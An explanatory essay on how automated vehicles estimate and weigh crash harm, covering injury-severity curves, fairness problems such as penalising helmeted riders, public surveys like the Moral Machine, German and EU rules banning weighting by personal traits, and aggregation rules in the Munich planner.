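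When a vehicle is choosing only between injuries, its choice depends on the fractions rather than the dollar figure. That figure has risen from $9.1 million to $14.2 million since the 2012 base year without changing how many broken arms equal a death. According to the guidance, a constant value suits only small risks, because the amount people will pay stops rising in proportion to the risk once it takes up much of their income. A constant value therefore fits ordinary overtaking better than an emergency in which somebody has a 50% chance of dying.

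### How the Munich planner estimates harm

A vehicle cannot observe an injury in advance, so it has to predict one from speeds, masses and angles. The Munich planner first calculates how much the collision would change each party's velocity. For party A, hit by or hitting party B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two move off together after the impact, a simplification that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also makes.

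Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's velocity changes by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s. If the car instead hits an identical car head-on, with both travelling at 10 m/s, each car's velocity changes by 10 m/s. That is about the same change as the pedestrian's, but the people in the cars have seat belts and crumple zones to protect them.

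The second step therefore uses different curves for protected people, who are inside vehicles, and unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Both have the form

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where H is harm, and the planner's developers estimated the three coefficients from American crash records. This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off towards 1. The coefficient c₁ sets how steep it is, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Strictly, H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, and the planner uses that probability as its measure of harm. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, shows that the unprotected curve gives more harm for the same change in velocity.

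In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side caused more harm than the same impacts on the passenger side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger treated this difference as a bias and made the two sides equal. Calling it a bias is debatable, since there is nobody to injure in an empty seat. A vehicle that only minimised expected harm, and could not detect who was in the other car, would hit the passenger side rather than the driver's side. The correction accepts slightly more expected harm to protect the people who do sit on the passenger side.

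Logistic curves also never quite reach zero, so the model assigns some harm even to a collision that changes nobody's velocity. A car that hits a pedestrian hardly slows down, as in the example, so its occupants are always near the bottom of their curve, and the model assigns them a small harm that they would almost never suffer. Geisslinger expects the nonzero minimum not to matter because two objects at a standstill do not collide, but that reason does not cover this case.

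### Comparing a pedestrian with a crumple zone

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, built a severity function for one dilemma. A car is 10 metres from a rigid barrier and cannot stop in time. It brakes, and either stays on course and hits the barrier or steers into a group of pedestrians. They measured harm to pedestrians by impact speed and harm to occupants by how far the front of the car crumples. They calculated the crumpling from a simulated Toyota Yaris, simplified to a mass on a spring. Beyond 0.59 metres of crumpling, the damage begins to reach the passenger compartment.

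Crumpling is measured in metres and speed in metres per second, so the two can't be compared directly. The model matches them at five levels and gives each level a cost.

| Level | Crumpling | Pedestrian impact speed | Cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0.27 m | 6.7 m/s | 1 |
| D | 0.42 m | 11.2 m/s | 4 |
| C | 0.58 m | 15.6 m/s | 36 |
| B | 0.73 m | 20.1 m/s | 576 |
| A | 0.89 m | 24.6 m/s | 14,400 |

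The levels are fuzzy sets, so a value between two levels belongs partly to each. A car that starts at 20 m/s hits a pedestrian at 17.32 m/s. That speed belongs 62.55% to level C and 37.45% to level B, so the cost is 0.6255 × 36 + 0.3745 × 576, or about 238 per pedestrian. Pickering and Burnham used squared factorials as the costs to make the car avoid grave collisions. Level B is the fourth level, so its cost is (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)², or 576.

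With two occupants, the same car crumples by 0.687 metres against the barrier. This depth belongs 29.46% to level C and 70.54% to level B, which gives an injury score of about 417 per occupant and 834 for both. The paper prints a total of 390 because it swaps the two percentages. Hitting two pedestrians scores 476, so the error makes the car choose the barrier when it would hit the pedestrians under the paper's own equations.

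The next table corrects that error and shows the largest group of pedestrians that the car would hit to avoid hitting the barrier. For 16 m/s, it uses the values in the paper's tables, which contradict the paper's text.

| Speed before braking | One occupant | Two occupants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m/s | none | 1 |
| 16 m/s | 1 | 2 |
| 20 m/s | 1 | 3 |

At the highest speed, the car hits three pedestrians to spare two occupants, although the paper assumes that everyone has equal value. This is partly because the cost scale is steep and the second occupant's weight makes the car crumple further. A more basic reason is that the scale treats an occupant and a pedestrian as about equally hurt at the same impact speed. The Yaris crumples by roughly 0.58 metres when it hits a barrier at 15.6 m/s, and level C pairs that amount of crumpling with a car hitting a pedestrian at the same speed.

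That is hard to believe, because the speed is 35 mph, at which American testers routinely crash cars into barriers, and Pickering and Burnham themselves describe level C as not fatal for occupants. In a British study they cite, every pedestrian struck at 50 to 60 km/h, which includes this speed, had severe or fatal injuries. The Munich model is more plausible here because it has a higher curve for unprotected people. A designer can therefore favour occupants without giving them extra weight, by equating a crash with a pedestrian impact that does more harm.

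Pickering and Burnham also report that their utilitarian rule produced a lower total cost than always staying on course, for instance 1,531 compared with 2,150 for the cases with two occupants. This is little evidence about real injuries, because the rule picks the option with the lower cost in every case and the comparison uses those same costs.

### What the shape of the curve does

Suppose a vehicle must hit either one person, changing that person's velocity by 12 m/s, or three people, changing each one's velocity by 5 m/s. The better option depends on how steeply injury severity rises with the change in velocity.

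| Severity in proportion to | One person | Three people | Vehicle hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Δv | 12 | 15 | one |
| Δv² | 144 | 75 | three |
| Δv⁴ | 20,736 | 1,875 | three |

With a linear curve, several light impacts can outweigh a grave one. A steep enough curve makes the grave impact outweigh the light ones, and in this example the choice switches at a power of about 1.25. Powers of two and four both appear in practice. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) uses a formula in which the risk of death for a car's occupants rises with the fourth power of the change in velocity, so doubling the change multiplies the risk by 16.

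A curve can be steep because injuries become much more likely at higher speeds, which is a question of fact, or because a designer thinks grave injuries deserve far more weight than light ones, which is a moral judgement. Pickering and Burnham's squared factorials mostly reflect a moral judgement, since no crash data show that level B is exactly 16 times as bad as level C.

The Munich planner's logistic curve is steep in the middle but almost flat at the top, where a serious injury is nearly certain, so braking there barely lowers the score. In the British pedestrian study, 89% of pedestrians struck at 50 to 60 km/h had severe injuries and 11% died, while above 60 km/h half had severe injuries and half died. If the score is the probability of an injury that is at least severe, it is 1 for both groups, and braking from the higher band to the lower doesn't reduce it. If a severe injury instead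 counts as 0.105 of a death, the same braking reduces the score from about 0.55 to 0.20.

Bands set by hand can also understate the differences between the most severe collisions. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for judging how safely a vehicle perceives its surroundings, gives a collision with a 50% chance of death a severity of 0.8 and one with certain death a severity of 1, so the score rises by only a quarter when the probability of death doubles.

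One remedy is to estimate a separate curve for each MAIS level and multiply the probability of each level by its official fraction. Such curves already exist, and *Will it stop?* (2026) proposes using them to estimate the consequences when automatic emergency braking fails. They need care because researchers fit them separately, so they can contradict each other. Anyone with a grave injury also counts as injured, but *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) notes that, for rear-end collisions, the curve for any injury is poorly consistent with the curves for graver injuries once the change in velocity exceeds 85 km/h.

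The remedy would also force designers to say how much worse death is than a lifelong disability. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* deliberately leaves this open. That is understandable, but using MAIS3+ does not avoid the question, because the measure counts a death, a lifelong disability and an open arm fracture as equally bad, and a moderate injury as nothing. Geisslinger defends the measure by assuming that the probability of a MAIS3+ injury rises and falls with the overall severity of a crash. This is reasonable when the planner compares two speeds for the same pedestrian, but less so when it compares a pedestrian with a car's occupant, because equal chances of a serious injury need not mean equal chances of death.

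### The records behind the curves

The Munich planner's curves are based on the Crash Report Sampling System, a collection of police-reported crashes in the United States. American police record injuries on a five-category scale, from "property damage only" to "fatal", which is coarser than the MAIS. FMCSA describes how analysts convert between the two scales. In Europe, police at the scene correctly distinguish serious from slight injuries in only about 60% of cases, according to *Serious Road injuries* (Yannis and Bos, 2024). American officers may do better, but they face the same difficulty of judging internal injuries at the roadside.

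Whitten (2025), in *Serious injury data*, a presentation for the European Commission, says that police data often under-report crashes involving cyclists, e-scooter riders and motorcyclists. A severity curve gives the share of recorded crashes that cause a serious injury, so under-reporting could bias it in either direction. If most of the unreported crashes are minor, the curve exaggerates the danger to cyclists and makes the vehicle more careful around them. If officers often record serious injuries as slight, the curve understates the danger and makes the vehicle less careful. If serious and minor crashes go unreported at the same rate, the curve does not shift but rests on fewer cases.

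Hospital records are more accurate, but countries collect them unevenly. *How does the Dutch number of road injuries compare to that elsewhere?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports 13 MAIS3+ injuries per road death in the Netherlands and 0.6 in Poland. Part of that gap comes from differences in reporting, so a manufacturer that fitted a curve to each country's records could make its cars drive differently in the two countries for no good reason.

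Small samples add noise. The British pedestrian study covered only 108 collisions, and its share of deaths fell from 13% at 40 to 50 km/h to 11% at 50 to 60 km/h, almost certainly by chance. The Munich planner avoids such dips by fitting one smooth curve to all unprotected road users, but this gives cyclists the same curve as pedestrians, even if the two groups tend to suffer different injuries.

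The curves also describe an average body, although older people are more fragile (European Commission, 2021). Pickering and Burnham hold age fixed, and one of the fatality curves they draw on is for a 40-year-old. The Munich planner excludes age and other personal characteristics by design, partly to comply with ethics committees' requirements.

If the car in the earlier example hit a 25 kg child instead of a 75 kg adult, the child's velocity would change by 9.8 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s. The equations include no other difference between the two, although a bonnet that strikes an adult's thigh may strike a small child's chest or head. The planner would therefore estimate almost the same harm for both and leave almost the same gap around each.

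## How a neutral harm measure can single out certain road users

A utility function that gives everyone the same weight can still repeatedly direct the vehicle towards the same kinds of people. When the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two people, total harm is lowest if it hits the one who would be hurt less. The function therefore favours hitting the better-protected person, and it does so more consistently as the software predicts injury more accurately.

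### The cheaper car and the safer car

Goodall described this effect in 2014 using choices between two collisions. If the function measures harm in dollars, the vehicle hits the cheaper of two cars. If the crash is severe enough to make injury likely, it hits the car with the better safety rating. It might also choose the car whose design would do the least damage when the two collide, a property engineers call crash compatibility. Goodall accepts that this last method may improve safety but calls it morally unacceptable because it unfairly targets safer vehicles.

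The designer's choice of unit for measuring harm can determine which car owners bear the extra risk. If the vehicle must hit either a new car with a top safety rating or an old, cheap one with a poor rating, a function that minimises repair costs selects the old car, while one that minimises injuries selects the new car.

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Lin (2016) argues that what a car should hit depends on whom it is designed to protect. A car designed to protect only its own occupants should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle instead of a lorry, or a child instead of an adult. A car designed to put other people first should hit the heavier vehicle, or a Volvo with a reputation for safety instead of a Ford Pinto, a model prone to exploding on impact. Lin thinks the second policy may be better both legally and ethically, because other people's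 injuries would be milder and whoever brings an automated vehicle onto the road has introduced the risk.

He still objects that either policy somewhat resembles a military targeting algorithm. Volvo owners would bear a burden through no fault of their own, perhaps only because they care about safety. The military comparison goes too far, since a harm-minimising vehicle is not designed to hit anyone and would avoid the Volvo if it could. Even so, the owner is in more danger than if the software could not recognise a Volvo.

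### The helmet

Both Goodall and Lin use the example of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. Suppose the vehicle must hit one of them, and that the harm is 0.6 to a bare-headed rider and 0.4 to a helmeted one. (These figures are invented.)

If neither rider wears a helmet, hitting either would cause the same harm, 0.6, so each has an even chance of being hit. Each rider's expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total is 0.6. If one of them puts on a helmet, hitting that rider would cause a harm of 0.4, so the vehicle hits that rider every time. The total expected harm falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but the helmeted rider's rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while the other rider's falls from 0.3 to zero.

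The table gives one rider's expected harm for each combination of choices.

| This rider | Other rider bare-headed | Other rider helmeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare-headed | 0.3 | 0 |
| Helmeted | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. If both therefore ride without one, each has an expected harm of 0.3, compared with 0.2 if both wore helmets. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

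A vehicle that ignored helmets and chose at random between riders would remove the penalty for wearing one, because a helmet would always reduce its wearer's expected harm from 0.3 to 0.2. When only one rider wears a helmet, this vehicle would cause an average harm of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the harm-minimising vehicle. Even a utilitarian might accept the extra 0.1 if both riders would otherwise give up their helmets, which would raise the average harm to 0.6.

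### Would riders take their helmets off?

Lin thinks that some riders might stop wearing helmets, and that sales of brands known for safety, such as Volvo and Mercedes-Benz, might also decline. The incentive to go without a helmet would probably be weak. A helmet reduces its wearer's expected harm by 0.2 in every ordinary crash, in which no software is choosing between riders. In a forced choice, it increases the wearer's expected harm by 0.2 if the other rider has a helmet and by 0.1 if not. A rider who cared only about his own safety would therefore leave the helmet at home only if he expected more forced choices than ordinary crashes, or more than twice as many if most other riders were bare-headed. Forced choices are surely much rarer than that. News reports of cars that target helmeted riders might still discourage some people from wearing helmets, since people do not always calculate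 the risks.

The fairness objection applies even if nobody changes their behaviour, because a rider who keeps wearing a helmet is still put at greater risk for it. Human drivers would spread this risk more randomly, but identical software picks the helmeted rider every time. Goodall points out that riders without helmets may therefore consistently benefit while helmeted riders lose.

In ordinary driving, the vehicle usually decides how much room to give each road user rather than whom to hit, and the effect is milder. Suppose it passes between two riders with two metres of room to divide between them, and the chance of hitting either rider halves with every 20 centimetres added to that rider's gap. If neither wears a helmet, total expected harm is lowest when the vehicle drives exactly in the middle. If one puts on a helmet, the position with the lowest total is about 6 centimetres closer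 to that rider.

The helmeted rider is then about 22% more likely to have a collision than before, but each collision does a third less harm, so his expected harm falls by about 18%. The other rider's expected harm also falls by about 18%, because the vehicle keeps further away. If the vehicle had stayed in the middle, the helmet would have reduced its wearer's expected harm by 33% and left the other rider's unchanged. The function has in effect transferred part of the helmet's benefit from its wearer to the other rider.

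Moving those 6 centimetres lowers the total by only 2% compared with staying in the middle, so a designer who made the software ignore helmets when passing people would give up very little safety. The case for using information about helmets is stronger in a forced choice, where it lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.4, but that is also where it penalises the person wearing the helmet.

### Age, sex and the chance of survival

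Accurately predicting injury requires accounting for both people's bodies and their equipment. Goodall quotes comparisons by Leonard Evans that cover alcohol and passengers as well as sex and age. In a crash between a drunk driver and a sober one, the drunk driver is twice as likely to die, because alcohol affects many organs. A driver travelling alone is 14% more likely to die than one with a passenger, whose weight makes the car heavier.

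Goodall imagines a vehicle that uses facial recognition to estimate the age, sex and drunkenness of nearby drivers and adjusts its utility function accordingly. If it minimised expected deaths, it would hit a man rather than a woman of similar age, and a 20-year-old rather than a 70-year-old. It would also hit a sober driver rather than a drunk one, which very few people would defend. A driver with a passenger is slightly more likely to survive than one who is alone, but the passenger could die too, so a vehicle that counts everyone's death would usually hit the lone driver.

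Counting years of life instead of deaths can reverse the choice between ages. The next table assumes that a collision has a 10% chance of killing the 20-year-old and a 30% chance of killing the 70-year-old, in line with Evans's ratio. It also assumes that the 20-year-old has 60 years left to live and the 70-year-old has 15.

| The function minimises | 20-year-old | 70-year-old | Vehicle hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
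| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.3 | the 20-year-old |
| Expected life-years lost | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | the 70-year-old |

With these probabilities, the choice switches once the younger person has more than three times as many years left. The choice between a man and a woman does not switch, because women are more likely to die in Evans's comparison and also live longer on average. Both measures therefore direct the vehicle towards the man.

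In the first row of the table, age only helps to predict who will die, and every death counts the same. In the second, age also changes how much a death counts. The US Department of Transportation assigns every life the same value, which rules out the second use of age but allows the first. A designer can therefore sincerely say that the function gives every life equal value even though it treats the young and the old very differently.

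Lin isolates the second use with a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, and will certainly kill whichever one it hits. Some people would spare the girl because she has her life ahead of her. Lin replies that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, commits its more than 430,000 members not to discriminate by age, and that age discrimination here seems as wrong as discrimination by race or religion. He is also uneasy about leaving the choice to chance, since that means choosing between lives without deliberation.

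The comparison with race is open to question. Anyone who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule that favoured the young could treat everybody alike over a whole lifetime, while a rule that favoured one race could not. But an 80-year-old in the car's path today did not benefit from such a rule when she was young.

### What people accept

The largest survey of such choices is the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Users chose who would die when a self-driving car could stay on course or swerve but could not avoid killing somebody. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) summarises the main findings as preferences for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare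 women, fit people and people of high social status.

Such preferences do not settle what engineers should do. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Goodall objects that respondents suggested some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Hölzer reports that the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on the experiment, says the team included social status to show the limits of using such studies to set policy.

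Moral Machine users could not say that a trait should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to choose which kind of person a car should kill, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The second group had the added option of treating people equally, and 97.9% chose it for men and women.

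In *Reply to*, their response to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team argue that the wording favoured the third option, because the first two options refer to killing while the third refers only to treating lives equally. They say the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

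Paulo and colleagues then made the third option more concrete. They argue that an impartial car still needs a rule for choosing what to do, because impartiality only determines what it must ignore. Their 102 participants could choose to save one person, save the other, or apply an impartial rule: stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, compared with 67% for picking at random and 61% for alternating.

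The table shows how many people chose the impartial option in the two studies that spelled out what it meant.

| Trait | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Opposition to using gender or status is largely consistent across different wordings, but opinion on age depends on how researchers ask. The Moral Machine's follow-up shows a similar pattern. Users could set a slider for each trait, with equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. They most often chose equality for gender, fitness and status, but still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced where people left it. Awad and colleagues found similar results among only those people who had moved the slider in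 question, but this restriction does not entirely remove the influence of the starting point.

Conduct may be another exception to equal treatment. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1% of participants wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Where helmets are compulsory, some of these participants might want the car to hit a rider without a helmet, even though hitting a rider with one would minimise harm. Lin notes that anyone who justifies this choice by the bare-headed rider's recklessness is arguing about justice rather than harm.

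In all these studies the victim is certain to die, so they show how far people think traits should affect the value of a life, but not whether people would let a car use age to predict injury. Someone who wants the old and the young treated equally might still want a car to leave a frail pedestrian more room. The helmet case does involve unequal injuries, and when the robotics site Robohub polled its readers on it, participants preferred random chance to an informed decision. That fits the fairness objection, but an informal poll of a robotics site's readers is weak evidence about the public.

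### What the law forbids

Lawmakers have mostly chosen equal treatment, even for age. Paulo and Kirchmair defend this choice in a book that Hölzer reviews. They use human rights to decide when surveys and moral theories give no clear answer, and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. Hölzer doubts that appealing to human rights adds an independent moral reason, since the human right may rest on the same ethical arguments that failed to settle the question.

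Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took the same position in 2017. The ninth guideline of its code prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the same guideline.

A version of this ban became law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, set three requirements for a vehicle's accident-avoidance system in section 1e:

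- its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm;
- if harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority;
- if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics.

The section covers Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human driver in an approved area. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, different sections govern Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over when asked. Manufacturers had not introduced either kind in significant numbers by May 2026, so the ban has probably had little effect on the road so far.

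The third requirement clearly rules out valuing a 20-year-old's life above a 70-year-old's. It probably also rules out using age to predict who will die, if that prediction determines whom the vehicle endangers, though a manufacturer could argue that predicting an injury is not the same as weighting a person. The wording covers only unavoidable danger to life, so on a natural reading it does not apply to how much room a vehicle leaves when it passes somebody. The clause also does not define a personal characteristic. A helmet might not be one, and a car's safety rating almost certainly is not. If a helmet is not one, the first requirement, to reduce harm, could even be read as requiring the vehicle to hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without.

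The European Union adopted a similar ban for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. According to the German research service, EU-wide approval of Level 4 vehicles was still limited to small series of up to 1,500 as of May 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a more general standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Automated vehicles can meet an overall standard like this while making one group of road users less safe. Goodall notes that society might reject an improvement in total safety if fewer people died in vehicles but more cyclists were killed.

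UN Regulation 157 does more to prevent the helmet problem, without mentioning traits, because it does not let a vehicle swerve into another road user. In Lin's version of the case, the two motorcyclists are in the lanes on either side, so the vehicle has to brake in its own lane and the software has no opportunity to compare the riders. Like the German clause, though, this limit applies to emergencies and does not affect how a vehicle divides space in ordinary traffic.

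### Does leaving the traits out remove the bias?

Suppose a designer complies with these rules by deleting age from the function. The vehicle then assigns both the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old the average 20% chance of death, so it hits each half the time. Their actual risks of death are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the older driver still bears three times the risk. Expected deaths total 0.2, twice what they would be if the vehicle used age and always hit the younger driver.

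With age deleted from the function, the two drivers have the same chance of a collision but different chances of survival. To equalise their risks, the vehicle would have to hit the younger driver three times as often, which would require knowing their ages. The remaining difference comes from their bodies, not the software, so it is reasonable not to call it a bias. Still, the older driver is safer with a function that uses age to predict deaths than with one that ignores it.

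Other inputs still distinguish between people, most obviously mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg automated vehicle must hit one of two stationary cars at 10 m/s. One car weighs 1,000 kg and the other 2,000 kg, and each of the three vehicles carries one person. Under the Munich planner's momentum formula, hitting the light car changes that car's velocity by 6 m/s and the automated vehicle's by 4 m/s. With the heavy car, the changes are 4.3 and 5.7 m/s. If harm rises with the square of the velocity change, the scores are as follows.

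| Whose harm counts | Light car | Heavy car | Vehicle hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the automated vehicle's occupant | 16 | 32.7 | the light car |
| Only the other car's occupant | 36 | 18.4 | the heavy car |
| Both equally | 52 | 51 | the heavy car |

None of these calculations uses a personal characteristic, but each singles out the owners of one kind of car. When both occupants count equally, the result narrowly favours hitting the car whose weight is proportionally closer to the vehicle's own. This is a simple form of the crash compatibility that Goodall objected to, and the formula produces it without any instruction about types of car. Mass can also stand in for a trait that the designer has left out of the calculation. If older people in a town mostly drive small cars, a vehicle that protects its own occupants will put older people at greater risk even though it has no data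 on age.

If the function also left out the class of road user, the results would be worse. It would treat a cyclist like a person inside a car, underestimate the cyclist's injuries and pass too close. Goodall's proposal for a first generation of ethical vehicles instead includes protecting vulnerable road users among the rules he expects to be widely accepted.

There are good reasons to let a vehicle consider road-user class but not age or sex. Most people change class several times a day, so a driver who gives way to pedestrians in the morning benefits from the same rule when walking at lunchtime. Pedestrians and cyclists also put other people in much less danger than drivers do. Class is more practical to use as well because, according to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status. These reasons do not justify considering helmets or safety ratings. Using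 them in a forced choice puts people in danger because they took precautions. Helmets and safety ratings are not personal characteristics, so a ban on using such characteristics does not cover some of the clearest cases of unfair treatment.

A designer could instead distinguish between uses of information about how easily people are hurt. A vehicle could use it to slow down near a school or a care home, which would delay its occupants slightly. Using the same information to decide which of two people to hit would protect one by endangering the other. Most of the objections in this debate, including Lin's, would not apply to slowing down, because it protects frail people without shifting the risk to anyone else.

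Bigman and Gray suggest that cars can value lives equally by ignoring features such as age, or by not detecting them at all. This prevents a deliberate preference for one group, but not an accidental difference, such as a detector that misses children more often than adults. Manufacturers can find such a difference only by comparing results for each group, so they need to know the ages of the people in the test data, even if the vehicle never uses age on the road.

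## Adding up harm across people

Once the software has a risk for each road user on each trajectory, it needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one score per trajectory. The utilitarian rule adds them up. In the example of the bus on the bridge, the vehicle went over the edge because that trajectory had the lowest total risk. This more than doubled the risk to its occupant compared with a head-on crash, mainly to spare 20 passengers a few bruises each. Minimising only the highest individual risk would have led to the head-on crash, however many people the bus carried.

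### Why not just the total?

Adding up expected harm does not account for who bears the risk. Geisslinger illustrates this with two people and two options. In the first option, one person has a 50% chance of the worst possible harm, 1.0, and the other is safe, so the total expected harm is 0.5. In the second, each person has a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6, so the total is 0.6. Minimising the total means choosing the first option, which puts all the risk on one person.

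A utilitarian can reply that if such choices arise often and everybody is equally likely to be the exposed person, each person's average risk is 0.25 under the first option and 0.3 under the second, so everyone has a reason to prefer the first. The reply fails if the exposed person is always a cyclist, because cyclists would then face a risk of 0.5 each time instead of 0.3, while other people benefited.

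Two other rules do take account of who bears the risk. An equality rule makes people's risks as similar as possible, and a maximin rule makes the worst outcome as mild as possible. Geisslinger shows that using any one of the three rules alone can lead to a choice many people would reject.

| Rule used alone | Chooses | Rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
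| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Maximin | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The case against equality is strong because the rule selects the worst possible harm for two people over a trivial risk to one. The case against maximin is weaker because the total expected harms are close, at 1.1 and 1.0, and a person could reasonably prefer a certain injury to an even chance of the worst one.

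Geisslinger also considers choosing at random, which some readers preferred in the helmet poll. He rejects it because it would be hard to justify a vehicle that did not take the trajectory it rated best. His argument assumes that the rating already accounts for fairness, which people who favour a random choice dispute.

### Three terms and an exponent

An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that vehicles manage risk by shared ethical principles, and the Munich planner combines several such principles in a weighted sum. The planner first excludes trajectories above its maximum acceptable risk, then applies the sum to the rest. The first three terms are given below, where n is the number of road users, R is a person's risk, and H is the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

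- **Average risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n. The developers call this the Bayes principle, a name from the ethics of risk. It is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people.
- **Inequality:** J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / (n(n − 1)/2). This is the average difference in risk over every pair of people.
- **Worst harm:** J_M = (max H_i)^γ. This is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1.

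The planner multiplies the terms by the weights w_B, w_E and w_M and adds them up. The lowest score wins.

Suppose the vehicle can either pass close to a cyclist (option 1) or cross the centre line towards an oncoming car (option 2). The figures are invented.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupant's risk | 0.01 | 0.04 | |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.08 | 0.04 | |
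| Other driver's risk | 0 | 0.03 | |
| Worst harm to anyone | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| J_B | 0.030 | 0.037 | 1 |
| J_E | 0.053 | 0.007 | 2 |
| J_M with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average-harm and worst-harm terms favour option 1, and the equality term favours option 2. If all three terms have a weight of 1, the result depends on γ.

| γ | Score of option 1 | Score of option 2 | Vehicle chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
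| 1 | 0.583 | 0.843 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.151 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 2 |

The choice switches at a γ of about 14.4. When γ is 1, the worst harm makes up most of both scores and effectively determines the choice alone. When γ is 20, the worst harm contributes so little that equality determines the choice. The weights are equal at every γ, but they do not give the principles equal influence.

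The exponent γ is there because harm and risk differ so much in size. The worst harm in a scene may well be 0.5, while the average risk to the vehicle in Geisslinger's simulations was about 0.00003. He describes γ as an empirical factor that brings the worst-harm term into a similar range to the other terms. A γ of 15 would do this for a harm of 0.5, because 0.5¹⁵ is about 0.00003. But 0.8¹⁵ is about 0.035, so a designer who chose γ to match the average risk would also be making a large moral judgement, that a harm of 0.8 counts more than 1,000 times as much as a harm of 0.5.

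Geisslinger took his weights from an online survey with 247 usable responses, mostly from young men and mostly from Germany. Participants made nine choices between two ways of distributing risk, and he calculated which weights best fitted each person's answers. The mean weights were about 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm. With these weights, the vehicle in the example still chooses option 1 at a γ of 20 and switches only at about 23.

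The survey weights do not carry over exactly to the planner, because the two scale worst harm differently. In the survey's example question, person 1 has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 in option A, and person 2 is safe. In option B, person 1 has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and person 2 has a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both, so participants are choosing between less inequality in B and a milder worst harm in A. Geisslinger's design values count the difference in worst harm as 0.4, which is 1.0 minus 0.6, with no exponent. The planner raises worst harm to a high power, so the survey does not establish how much participants would want the resulting value to count.

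### Side effects of averaging and equalising

Dividing by n keeps the score in the same range however many people are nearby. Since n is the same for every trajectory, this doesn't affect comparisons of average risk alone, but it matters when the planner weighs risk against speed and comfort, which it does not divide by n. In option 1 the average risk is 0.03. If the vehicle detects 12 more pedestrians who are in no danger, the average drops to 0.006, although the cyclist is as likely to be hurt as before. Saving time then counts five times as much relative to her safety, an effect a designer would especially want to avoid on a crowded street.

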